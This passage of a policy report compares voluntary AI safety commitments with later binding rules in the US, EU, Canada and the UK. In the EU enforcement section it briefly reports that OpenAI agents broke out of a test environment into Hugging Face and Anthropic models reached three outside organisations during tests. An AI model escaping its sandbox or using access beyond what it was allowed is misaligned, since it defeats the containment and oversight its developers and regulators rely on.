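| 5. Marking of AI-made media | Turned into guidance | The Commerce Department had to study ways to label and detect such media, but companies had no duty to use them |
| 6. Public reports | Left out | Companies had to report to the government, not to the public |
| 7. Research on societal risks | Left out as a duty on companies | Agencies had to apply civil rights, consumer and privacy law to AI |
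| 8. Public benefit | Left out as a duty on companies | The government planned its own spending on AI research, education and training |

The order therefore made three promises partly mandatory, requiring only disclosure in each case. For example, companies had promised to limit access to their model weights, but the order only required them to report how they protected the weights. A company could have complied by honestly reporting poor security.

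The order gave the public very little beyond the public reports that companies had already promised. The reports it required went to officials, who had to treat them as confidential business information. People who wanted to know how a model had done in its safety tests still depended on the company's voluntary promise.

The order did apply more broadly than the 2023 commitments, which covered only the companies that signed them. Section 4.2(a) applied to any company above the threshold. That could have included xAI, which never joined the White House deal.

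### The Defense Production Act and the charge of overreach

A president needs authority from Congress to demand information from private companies. For section 4.2(a), Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed so that American industry could meet the country's defence needs. The act lets the president collect information for studies of whether industry can support the national defence.

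Some people thought from the beginning that using this law for AI was stretching it. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) described the administration as applying a 73-year-old national security law to a booming industry. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argued that the order's motives did not match its legal basis. It said that concerns about "societal harms", such as algorithmic discrimination and lost jobs, had driven the order, but that the power to require reports on this largely civilian technology came from a Cold War law about defence.

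The Commerce Department argued in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that makers of military vehicles, signals intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI models and would need more capable ones to stay competitive. It said the government therefore had to know which companies were building such models, how reliable the models were, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. The government also had to prepare defence companies for the possibility that hostile states or terrorists would use the models to develop weapons.

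This argument is fairly convincing for the security of weights and for tests on weapons and cyberattacks. A duty to watermark images or test for bias would be much harder to justify on the same grounds, which may be why the order made neither mandatory. The part of the act that Biden used also concerns collecting information, so it offered an obvious basis for making companies report tests but not for making them meet a safety standard. The objection was strongest against a permanent reporting system, which looks more like regulation than a study of industry. Apparently no court ruled on the objection before the order was revoked.

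### One survey and an unfinished rule

On 26 January 2024, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. Three days later, the White House announced that agencies had completed all the actions due within 90 days, according to *Biden-Harris announce key AI actions following landmark executive order* (Blair-Frasier, 2024).

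The Commerce Department reported in *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) that developers had notified it of red-team results, plans to train powerful models, and large computing clusters. For a time, companies were legally required to give the government the kind of information they had previously only promised to work towards sharing. Outsiders cannot know how complete or candid the reports were. In Blair-Frasier's article, Omri Weinberg, a co-founder of the security company DoControl, doubted that self-reporting would protect the country, because he expected anyone working against American interests to report falsely or not at all.

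A single survey goes out of date quickly, so on 11 September 2024 the department proposed to make reporting regular. Under the draft in the Federal Register, the process would have worked like this:

1. Each quarter, a company would notify the department if it was training a model above 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do so within six months.
2. The department would reply with questions on training, security and red-team results.
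3. The company would have 30 days to answer. If the answers were incomplete, it would have 14 days to correct them.
4. Once it had no more such activities, it would have to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters before it could stop reporting.

Beyond the topics listed in the order, the draft covered any other information about safety and reliability, or about risks to national security. That would have let officials ask about dangers nobody had thought of in 2023. The draft also dropped the requirement that a cluster be in a single data centre to count, but raised the connection speed required between its machines.

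The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and noted that the computing threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". Like the July promises, the rule applied mostly to future models.

Hodan Omaar, who had supported the 2023 commitments, objected to using computing thresholds to decide who had to report in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024). The threshold has an obvious weakness, since it measures how much computing went into training and not what the resulting model can do.

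The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election. The department had not issued a final rule when Biden left office, and it appears not to have issued one since.

### The AI Safety Institute and voluntary testing

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST so that the government could test models itself, as well as reading companies' accounts of their own tests. Vice-President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced it in Britain at the time of the Bletchley summit. The institute took on much of the technical work that the order had given NIST, and by October 2024 it had created a consortium of about 280 members, according to the Commerce Department.

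The institute had no power to demand a model, so it relied on new voluntary promises. In August 2024, ten months after the order, it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their public release. By the end of October it had completed its first pre-deployment test of an advanced model. The agreements were more specific than the promises of July 2023 because a named agency would do the testing. However, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier company.

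By late 2024 the administration required companies to report on their models but left them to choose whether to let the government examine the models. After taking office, Trump ended the reporting requirement and kept the voluntary examinations.

### The revocation and what survived it

Trump revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148, which rescinded dozens of his predecessor's actions. The AI order is item (ggg) of section 2, according to the notes to *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*.

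Trump gave fuller reasons three days later in a replacement, Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It described existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation and called for AI systems free from ideological bias. Its policy was to strengthen US global dominance in AI for the sake of prosperity, competitiveness and national security. It ordered a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order, so that they could suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. It also asked for an AI action plan within 180 days.

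The reporting duties were at most a low barrier. The Commerce Department had estimated that its quarterly rule would take companies 5,000 hours a year in total. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. The department wanted the rule, so its estimate may be too low, but the true figure would have to be many times higher to matter to a company training models of this size. A better argument for revocation was that reporting might lead to stricter controls, since Biden's order also directed the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways of regulating or overseeing models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction.

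The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports from developers and cluster owners, and with it the basis for the proposed quarterly rule. The underlying legal power remained in the Defense Production Act and an older order, Executive Order 13603, through which the Commerce Department had received its authority to survey industry. The department could therefore have sent out another survey, but the president no longer required it to.

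NIST's published guidance also survived, since it had never been binding, and so did the testing agreements. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick converted the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name. He made the Center the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing and research on commercial AI.

### What the Center does now

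The Center has tested more models than the institute did. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the Center had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could see what the underlying model could do. An official with this access may well learn more than one who reads a company's report under section 4.2(a).

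The administration extended the voluntary approach in Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, which asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to examine certain models before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government uses a classified assessment of cyber capabilities to decide which models are covered. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that the order puts no formal obligations on developers, but interprets it as recognizing that the government might need some role in the release of powerful models. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers decline to take part. It also noted that the same administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so the government has not always left the decision to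 the company.

The public learns little from any of this. Hsiao (2026) reported in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the Center had been told to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It then refused to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them and reached an agreement with the government in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. By contrast, the Commerce Department had published a draft of its 2024 reporting rule and asked for comments, although the companies' reports would have been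 secret.

The Center is also small and unsettled. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. In April the administration hired a director and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The Center has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials have begun reporting informally to the White House. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department for a plan to move three of the Center's senior staff to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics told the Associated Press that the new arrangement could lead officials to change or suppress findings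 to suit the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the Center more influence and money.

### Was the order the promised bridge?

There is a reasonable case that the commitments were a bridge to regulation. In September 2023 the White House called them a bridge to "government action", and the following month it issued Executive Order 14110. The order codified parts of the commitments, in some places following them subject by subject, and companies then filed reports under it. At least one binding rule therefore followed the commitments, though that is a narrower question than whether they were a bridge to regulation.

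It is less clear that the promises helped bring about the order. Biden said on the day of the July deal that he would take executive action within weeks, so he evidently decided to act before seeing how the promises worked out. The same White House negotiated the promises and issued the order, so their wording could be similar because staff used the same list of concerns for both. The promises may have made the order easier to draft and harder for companies to oppose, but the order would probably have come without them.

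A more serious objection is that the July text had called for new laws, and an executive order is not legislation. In May 2024, almost seven months after the order, Raimondo was still asking Congress to act, which suggests the administration did not think the order was enough. Gal Ringel, the head of the data privacy company Mine, also treated the order as a stopgap, calling it "a meaningful step forward" in Blair-Frasier's article, especially because comprehensive legislation did not seem close.

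Trump could not have revoked a statute by executive order, although a president can enforce one weakly. Even a final Commerce Department rule would have been harder to revoke than the order, because an agency must normally go through a new public process to withdraw a regulation. The department did not propose its rule until more than ten months after the order, and that delay left the duties dependent on the order alone.

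The White House does not seem to have treated the order as a replacement for the 2023 commitments. Apple joined them in July 2024, six months after the department sent out its mandatory survey. There would have been little point in asking anyone else to sign if the order had counted as regulation under the expiry clause.

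## The European Union: a voluntary code attached to a binding law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before the White House deal, so the 2023 commitments could have influenced only the Act's details. Any such influence is most likely to be in the Act's duties on frontier models, because the 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added those rules in negotiations that ran until December 2023, while companies were making promises in Washington and London. Unlike Biden's order, the Act is a statute and is still in force.

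### A pact to cover the wait

In May 2023, European Commissioner Thierry Breton and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met and agreed to work on a voluntary AI pact. Liboreiro (2023), in *'We can't afford to wait'*, reported that the AI Act could take up to three years to apply in full, and that the pact would limit the gravest risks until then. According to VOA, Breton also urged governments and the European Parliament to finalise the Act by the end of the year, which suggests he did not intend the pact to replace the law. His colleague Margrethe Vestager wanted the EU and the United States to set minimum standards before legislation came into force.

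The Commission turned Breton's idea into a scheme with the same name. Its call for interest, *AI Pact*, asked companies to start meeting the Act's requirements "ahead of the legal deadline". More than a hundred companies signed the first pledges in September 2024 (European Commission, *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges*, 2024). They promised to adopt a strategy for governing AI, to work out which of their systems the Act would probably class as high-risk (those used in hiring, for example), and to teach their staff about AI. The Commission says that the pledges have no legal force and that companies can sign them until the Act applies in full. It also invited signatories to report on their progress after twelve months.

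The AI Pact closely fits the stopgap reading. It led up to a particular law, with dates after which the Pact would no longer be needed. The expiry clause in the 2023 commitments specified neither a law nor a date.

### Three governments propose codes instead of rules

In November 2023, with negotiations on the Act nearly over, France, Germany and Italy tried to take frontier models out of it. Their joint paper opposed statutory regulation of "foundation models", the usual name at the time for large general-purpose models, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for the interim period, according to Table.Media's *Berlin, Paris and Rome only want self-commitment for foundation models* (2023). The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* explains that this self-regulation was mandatory in the sense that a code would bind the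 companies that chose to sign it.

Under the plan described in Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*, the Act would regulate AI systems and their uses, not the underlying models. Companies would publish data sheets on their models, including intended uses and the results of bias studies. They would follow principles that the G7 agreed in the Hiroshima AI Process, talks on advanced AI that Japan led in 2023. A European body would write guidelines. Euractiv's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct* (2023) reported that there would be no penalties at first.

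Three governments asked in writing for promises to replace legal duties already under negotiation, so their motive does not have to be inferred, as it does with the White House deal. They argued that the rules were untested. They were also under pressure from European developers, including Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's Mistral. AI experts protested to the German government in a letter on 28 November. One objection to the plan is that a small firm building a product on someone else's model would have had legal duties for the product, while the model's maker would have had only a code, even though only the maker could test or repair the model itself.

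The plan failed mainly because the three governments could not decide alone. An EU law of this kind needs the agreement of both the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote. Parliament had voted in June 2023 for binding duties on foundation models. In the Council, blocking a law takes at least four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy had nearly half the population but were only three. Blocking the models section could also have meant losing the rest of the Act, because European elections were due in June 2024. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 that kept legal duties for the models, and every member state approved it in February 2024.

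In the economists' model, a promise prevents a law by keeping the law's supporters from organising. In Brussels, those supporters had already organised and won a vote in Parliament, so the offer came too late to prevent the law in this way.

Still, the three governments got part of what they wanted. The final Act uses codes, though as a way to meet legal duties, and it delayed fines on model providers until a year after the duties began. That delay resembles the initial period without penalties that the governments requested in their paper, but this may be a coincidence, since EU laws often phase in enforcement.

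### What the law requires and what the code adds

The Act sets two levels of duty. Article 53 requires nearly all providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 applies only to models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm posed by the most capable models. Their providers must assess and reduce these risks, report serious incidents, protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack, and test the model, including by red-teaming.

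The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter said they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years and asked the Commission to update it.

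Article 55 doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. Article 56 tells the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to encourage codes of practice that fill in such details. If no adequate code was ready by August 2025, the Commission could write common rules itself, so companies had a reason to take part in the drafting. Independent experts produced three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final version appeared on 10 July 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025). The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last concerns Article 55.

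A company that signs the code can follow it to show that it complies with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than other ways of showing compliance. However, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the official text of the safety chapter, states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that refuses to sign has the same duties under Articles 53 and 55 and must prove by other adequate means that it meets them.

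"Voluntary" therefore has a narrower meaning in the EU than it had at the White House. A company that declined the 2023 commitments had no obligation to do what they described. In the EU, a company must comply with the law but can choose how to show that it does.

### The safety chapter and the earlier promises

Much of the safety chapter resembles the White House and Seoul texts. The table covers the chapter's main requirements. Some entries under Seoul refer to the White House list because the Seoul text repeats most of that list as best practice.

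| What signatories must do | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Write, follow and update a safety framework | No equivalent | Close match |
| Set levels of risk and decide whether a model's risk is acceptable | No equivalent | Close match: thresholds for intolerable risk |
| Explain how governments and other outsiders influence the decision to go ahead | No equivalent | Partial match: companies explain outsiders' part in assessing risk |
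| Test models for severe risks | Close match: promise 1 | Close match |
| Protect models against theft and misuse by insiders | Close match: promise 3 | Match, through the White House list |
| Report on each model to the AI Office | Partial match: promise 6 was to report to the public | Partial match |
| Track and report serious incidents | Partial match: promise 2, on sharing information | Partial match, through the White House list |
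| Estimate when a model will reach the next level of risk | No equivalent | No equivalent |

Some White House promises are missing from the chapter or have only a minor place in it. It has no separate commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws, to prioritise research on societal risks, or to use AI for public benefit. Binding rules elsewhere in the Act cover the marking of AI-made media. AI-generated content has had to carry machine-readable marks since August 2026, and more than 180 organisations had signed a separate code by then, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Under Biden's order, the same promise had remained guidance.

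The chapter is much more exact about timing than the promises are. A signatory must complete its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model that meets the systemic-risk conditions, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. It must also review the framework at least once a year, and sooner if a serious incident suggests its models are riskier than it thought.

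Before release, a signatory identifies the risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again.

But the company sets the standard it uses to make that decision. The code by Samwald and colleagues requires each signatory to describe and justify its own risk levels and its own criteria for accepting them. The AI Office can question a lax standard, which nobody had the authority to do under the White House deal. Even so, the code leaves much of the judgement to the companies, as that deal did.

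### Did the drafters borrow from the promises?

The safety chapter's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its principles, refer to the AI Act and other EU law but not to the White House, Bletchley or Seoul. The similarity of the frameworks is therefore evidence of influence only if the drafters had some way of learning what the earlier texts said.

Article 56 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to take account of "international approaches" when codes are drawn up. The drafters also worked with the companies. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) invited comments from members of the working groups, and the chairs credited feedback from providers, campaigners and independent experts. Bengio, who had told the Seoul summit that regulation would have to accompany its promises, chaired one of the working groups. The recitals call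 for signatories to adopt "at least the state of the art" in many cases, which in 2025 largely meant what leading companies were already doing under their own frameworks.

The best evidence is in recital 110 of the AI Act, which the chapter cites as part of the legal basis for safety frameworks. The recital lists risks that "international approaches" had identified, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, models that copy themselves, and bias. The July 2023 promise on red-teaming covers nearly the same subjects in the same order, and both texts describe the weapons risk in terms of lower barriers to entry.

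The wording probably reached Brussels through the G7, in which the EU participates. The G7's Hiroshima process code of conduct of October 2023 contains a very similar list. Two groups of drafters would be unlikely to arrive separately at the same order and some of the same phrases, even though researchers were already worrying about most of these dangers before the White House commitments of July 2023.

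A recital helps people interpret a law but creates no duty, so the borrowing is modest. It consists of a list of dangers that the code's drafters later turned into requirements. The framework requirement more likely came from Seoul and the companies' own policies. Influence could now also run the other way. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that the code would push developers towards safer practices, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought it might affect expectations of frontier developers worldwide.

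### Who signed, and why Meta refused

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, five of the first seven companies to sign at the White House, are on the list, as are Cohere and IBM from the later groups. Mistral and Aleph Alpha also signed, although both had wanted lighter rules in 2023. No major Chinese developer is on the list, although Zhipu had joined the Seoul commitments.

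Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, objected that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The text partly supports the first complaint. A duty to follow the state of the art changes as the field advances, the chapter must be interpreted by its purpose under the recitals, and a company that does everything in it may still have broken the law. But Article 55 is shorter and vaguer than the code, so a company that relies on the Article alone has less guidance.

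xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but considered the copyright provisions an overreach and other parts harmful to innovation. As a result, xAI must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

Meta had made the White House promises but refused to sign the EU code, a more demanding version that a regulator could use to check its compliance with the law. One refusal doesn't show how companies generally behave, especially since Meta's closest competitors signed. But it is a reason to be cautious about assuming that a company will find it awkward to resist a rule that matches its earlier promise.

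### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines for another year, as Soares (2026) explained in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts only in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

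During the first year, the AI Office relied on meetings with companies that it calls technical compliance dialogues. The European Commission says these meetings are still the office's "first tool of choice". If they are not enough, the office can now demand information, examine a model, require safeguards, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

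Companies and governments had meanwhile been asking for delay, and they got it for other parts of the Act. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The package did not postpone enforcement of the duties on general-purpose models. The delay also extended the wait that the AI Pact was meant to cover, which was originally short.

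The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that some makers of the most advanced models had received questions about protection against theft, access for outside testers, handling of outsiders' safety recommendations, and monitoring of models after release. The first two subjects closely resemble White House promises. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that more than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. A company that ignores a request gets a second one, and can be fined if it ignores that too.

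The first hard case came from two sets of incidents that summer. OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic models gained access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. According to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. If it had only voluntary commitments to rely on, it could not have required the companies to provide more.

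In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Bloomberg then reported that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By 6 December it had announced no formal investigation of either company under the Act.

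It is uncertain whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both sets of incidents took place during tests. Some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover them, while people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that they could count as a failure of risk assessment. The code could matter here because OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it, and signatories accept that they should assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release. But the code is a way of showing compliance with the Act, so breaking it may have no legal consequence if the Act does not apply. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) finds a similar gap in the duty to report, which covered the Hugging Face incident but may not cover future incidents.

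The AI Office is also short of staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 people when the new powers began. A year earlier, the chairs of the safety chapter had wanted 100 in the AI safety unit. An open letter that Uuk summarises asks EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what companies report, because the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the first months of enforcement will help decide whether companies take the code seriously or treat it as "a voluntary gesture".

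### Would the EU have regulated anyway?

The EU would almost certainly have regulated AI without the voluntary commitments, and it probably would have regulated frontier models too. The European Parliament voted for duties on foundation models, including risk reduction, cybersecurity and technical documentation, five weeks before the White House deal, so the companies' July promises cannot have caused that vote.

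But the duties on models were less secure than the Act as a whole, since three large governments nearly had them removed. If a fourth had joined, the EU might have had a law on uses of AI but only a code of conduct for models. People would then now cite Europe as a clear example of promises replacing rules.

The promises probably mattered more for the code. Its drafters had nine months to turn a few lines of law into detailed requirements. By then many leading developers had published safety frameworks, partly because of the deadline they had accepted at Seoul, so the drafters could assume that companies knew how to write one. Without that experience, they would have had to design more of the code from scratch or leave more of it vague. This is the "testbed" that METR described in 2023, although Europe decided to legislate before the test took place.

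The G7 principles show that a voluntary text can be used to argue for or against binding rules. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed the principles as a basis for self-regulation in place of legal duties on models. Within months, a recital in the AI Act included a list very like the one in the G7 code to explain why those duties were necessary.

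## Canada and the United Kingdom: voluntary steps towards laws that did not arrive

The EU attached its code to a law that had already passed. Canada published a voluntary code while its AI bill was before Parliament, and the bill then failed. Canada is the clearest test of the three readings because its government had named the law it was waiting for. In Britain, Conservative and Labour governments both said that binding rules would follow voluntary ones, but neither introduced an AI bill.

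### Canada's code and the bill it was waiting for

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was part of Bill C-27, which the Canadian government introduced in June 2022. It would have put duties on the companies behind "high-impact" AI systems and left most of the detail to later regulations. The bill passed second reading, the House of Commons vote on its general principles, in April 2023. That September, the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, announced a code of conduct for generative AI.

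The *Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Responsible Development and Management* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2023) sets out measures for firms to apply "in advance of binding regulation pursuant to the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act". The government's announcement called the code "a critical bridge" until the Act came into force, according to Insurance Portal's *Canadian artificial intelligence code of conduct is voluntary says minister*. The Canadian Marketing Association also described the code as a bridge in a note to its members (Clodman, 2023, *Canada releases voluntary generative AI Code*). Unlike the White House, Canadian ministers could point to a bill that was already in Parliament.

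The code has six principles:

| Principle | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Accountability | Manage risks in proportion to the firm's activities, share information with other firms, and have outsiders audit public systems before release |
| Safety | Assess foreseeable harms, including malicious use, and add safeguards |
| Fairness and equity | Check training data for quality and bias, and test for biased output |
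| Transparency | Publish a system's abilities, limits and types of training data, offer a free way to detect its output, and label systems that people might mistake for humans |
| Human oversight and monitoring | Watch for harmful uses after release and keep a database of incidents |
| Validity and robustness | Test widely, including by red-teaming, and assess cybersecurity |

Several of these measures resemble the White House promises, but those on outside audits and descriptions of training data go further. The code also covers general-purpose systems already in use, which the July 2023 commitments left out. Some of its measures apply to firms that only operate a system someone else built. Like the White House deal, it has no penalties.

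Fourteen organisations had signed the code by November 2023, including BlackBerry, the software company OpenText, the research institutes Mila and Amii, and Cohere, a Toronto developer of large language models that had joined the White House commitments in September. Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, refused to support the code. He wrote on X that Canada needed more builders, not more referees, and should let other countries regulate. Lütke evidently saw the code as the start of regulation rather than a way for companies to avoid it.

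### How the bill died

On 6 January 2025 the governor general accepted Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's request to prorogue Parliament, which ended the session. Blakes' *Digital policy issues face uncertain future after prorogation of Parliament* (2025) explains that prorogation kills every unfinished bill. That included C-27, which a House of Commons committee was still reviewing clause by clause, according to Gowling WLG's *Federal privacy reform*.

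There are better explanations for C-27's delay than the voluntary code, although the code had been in place for fifteen months when Parliament was prorogued and could in principle have made the bill seem less urgent. *Four cyber bills dead as Parliament prorogued* (The Wire Report, 2025) attributes the delay to partisan wrangling, which had brought the committee's work to a standstill. Most of C-27 concerned privacy, and this was the second Parliament in a row that had failed to update the privacy laws. The previous attempt died when the government called an election in 2021, two years before the AI code existed. A bill on online harms also died in the 2025 prorogation.

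According to the law firm McInnes Cooper (2025), AIDA's inclusion in a privacy bill surprised many people, and many saw the lack of significant prior consultation with industry or civil society as a serious problem. Because AIDA was tied to privacy reform, a dispute over either could delay both. *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (Attard-Frost, 2025) also says that AIDA died during a period of exceptional political turbulence.

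No minister or party appears to have argued that the code made AIDA unnecessary. In November 2024, while the bill was stuck in committee, the government announced ten more signatories, as Werner (2024) reported in *Canadian Organizations Sign On to Voluntary AI Code of Conduct*. The government had not withdrawn the bill, though a critic might say it was settling for signatures. The code may have made some committee members more relaxed about delay, but it would have been a minor cause of the bill's failure compared with a party dispute and the end of the session.

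### Canada after AIDA

MLT Aikins' *The legal landscape of generative AI in Canada* points out that reviving AIDA would have meant starting again with a new bill. Mark Carney, who succeeded Trudeau and won the 2025 election, showed little interest in doing so. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in June 2025 that Canada would move away from overemphasising warnings and regulation so that the economy could benefit from AI.

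The government's AI strategy of June 2026 focused on jobs, sovereignty and wider use of AI. Ha found it thin on safety (*PM Carney government's AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details*, 2026). It did include plans for legislation on narrower problems, including chatbot safety and surveillance pricing, which means using customers' data to decide what each of them pays (Karadeglija, *New federal AI strategy looks to close 'adoption gap,' build public trust*, 2026). A law on chatbots could overlap with parts of the code, but it would not be the general law that the code was written to precede. When reporters asked about AI safety in September 2026, Solomon said that Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" (Karadeglija, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*, 2026).

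The code has no end date and no provision for AIDA failing. It was meant to precede the bill but has outlasted it. The government doesn't appear to have withdrawn the code, and MLT Aikins was still explaining it to clients after the bill had died. It is less clear whether officials still check on the signatories, or ever did. The code would become a substitute if ministers used it as a reason not to write a new AIDA, but Solomon's stated reason for caution was the economy.

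### Sunak's case for waiting

The British government began by arguing against an early law. A week before the Bletchley summit, Sunak (2023) said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that the UK's answer was "not to rush to regulate". His reasons were a presumption in favour of innovation, which he called a point of principle, and the difficulty of writing "laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". He proposed that the state first learn to test the models itself, through a new AI Safety Institute.

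The second reason implies that the case for a law should grow as the institute learns more. The government accepted this in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, February 2024). It judged that an approach including voluntary measures for developers was "right today", but that every country would "ultimately" need some mandatory measures. It said it would legislate once understanding of the risks had matured. In a passage that Computer Weekly quotes, it also said countries would want binding rules if voluntary measures proved "incommensurate to the risk".

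This is closer to the substitute reading than anything Canadian ministers said. The UK government cited its voluntary arrangements as part of the reason it did not yet need a law. It set no test for when understanding would be mature enough to legislate, so it alone could decide when to stop waiting. But it opposed early legislation on other grounds too, and might have waited even if the companies had promised nothing.

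### Labour promises to make the agreements binding

Labour went into the July 2024 election promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and won a large majority. The King's Speech that month, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for legislation, was more tentative. The government would only "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", as Jones (2026) recounts in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*.

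Over the following months, ministers described plans for codification in almost exactly the sense used here. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told a *Financial Times* conference in November 2024 that the voluntary agreement on testing was "working, it's a good code", according to Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*. The bill would make such agreements legally binding and give the AI Safety Institute more independence. Makaryan (2024), in *Policy Highlights, Week of November 4, 2025*, reports that Kyle promised the bill for 2025. The House of Lords' *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records that a minister told peers later that month that the law would "build on the voluntary commitments" from Bletchley and Seoul. The government also promised to consult "shortly", according to SCL's *UK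 government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. In February 2025, Kyle (2025), in *The Government response to the Call for Views*, repeated that the government would deliver its manifesto promise.

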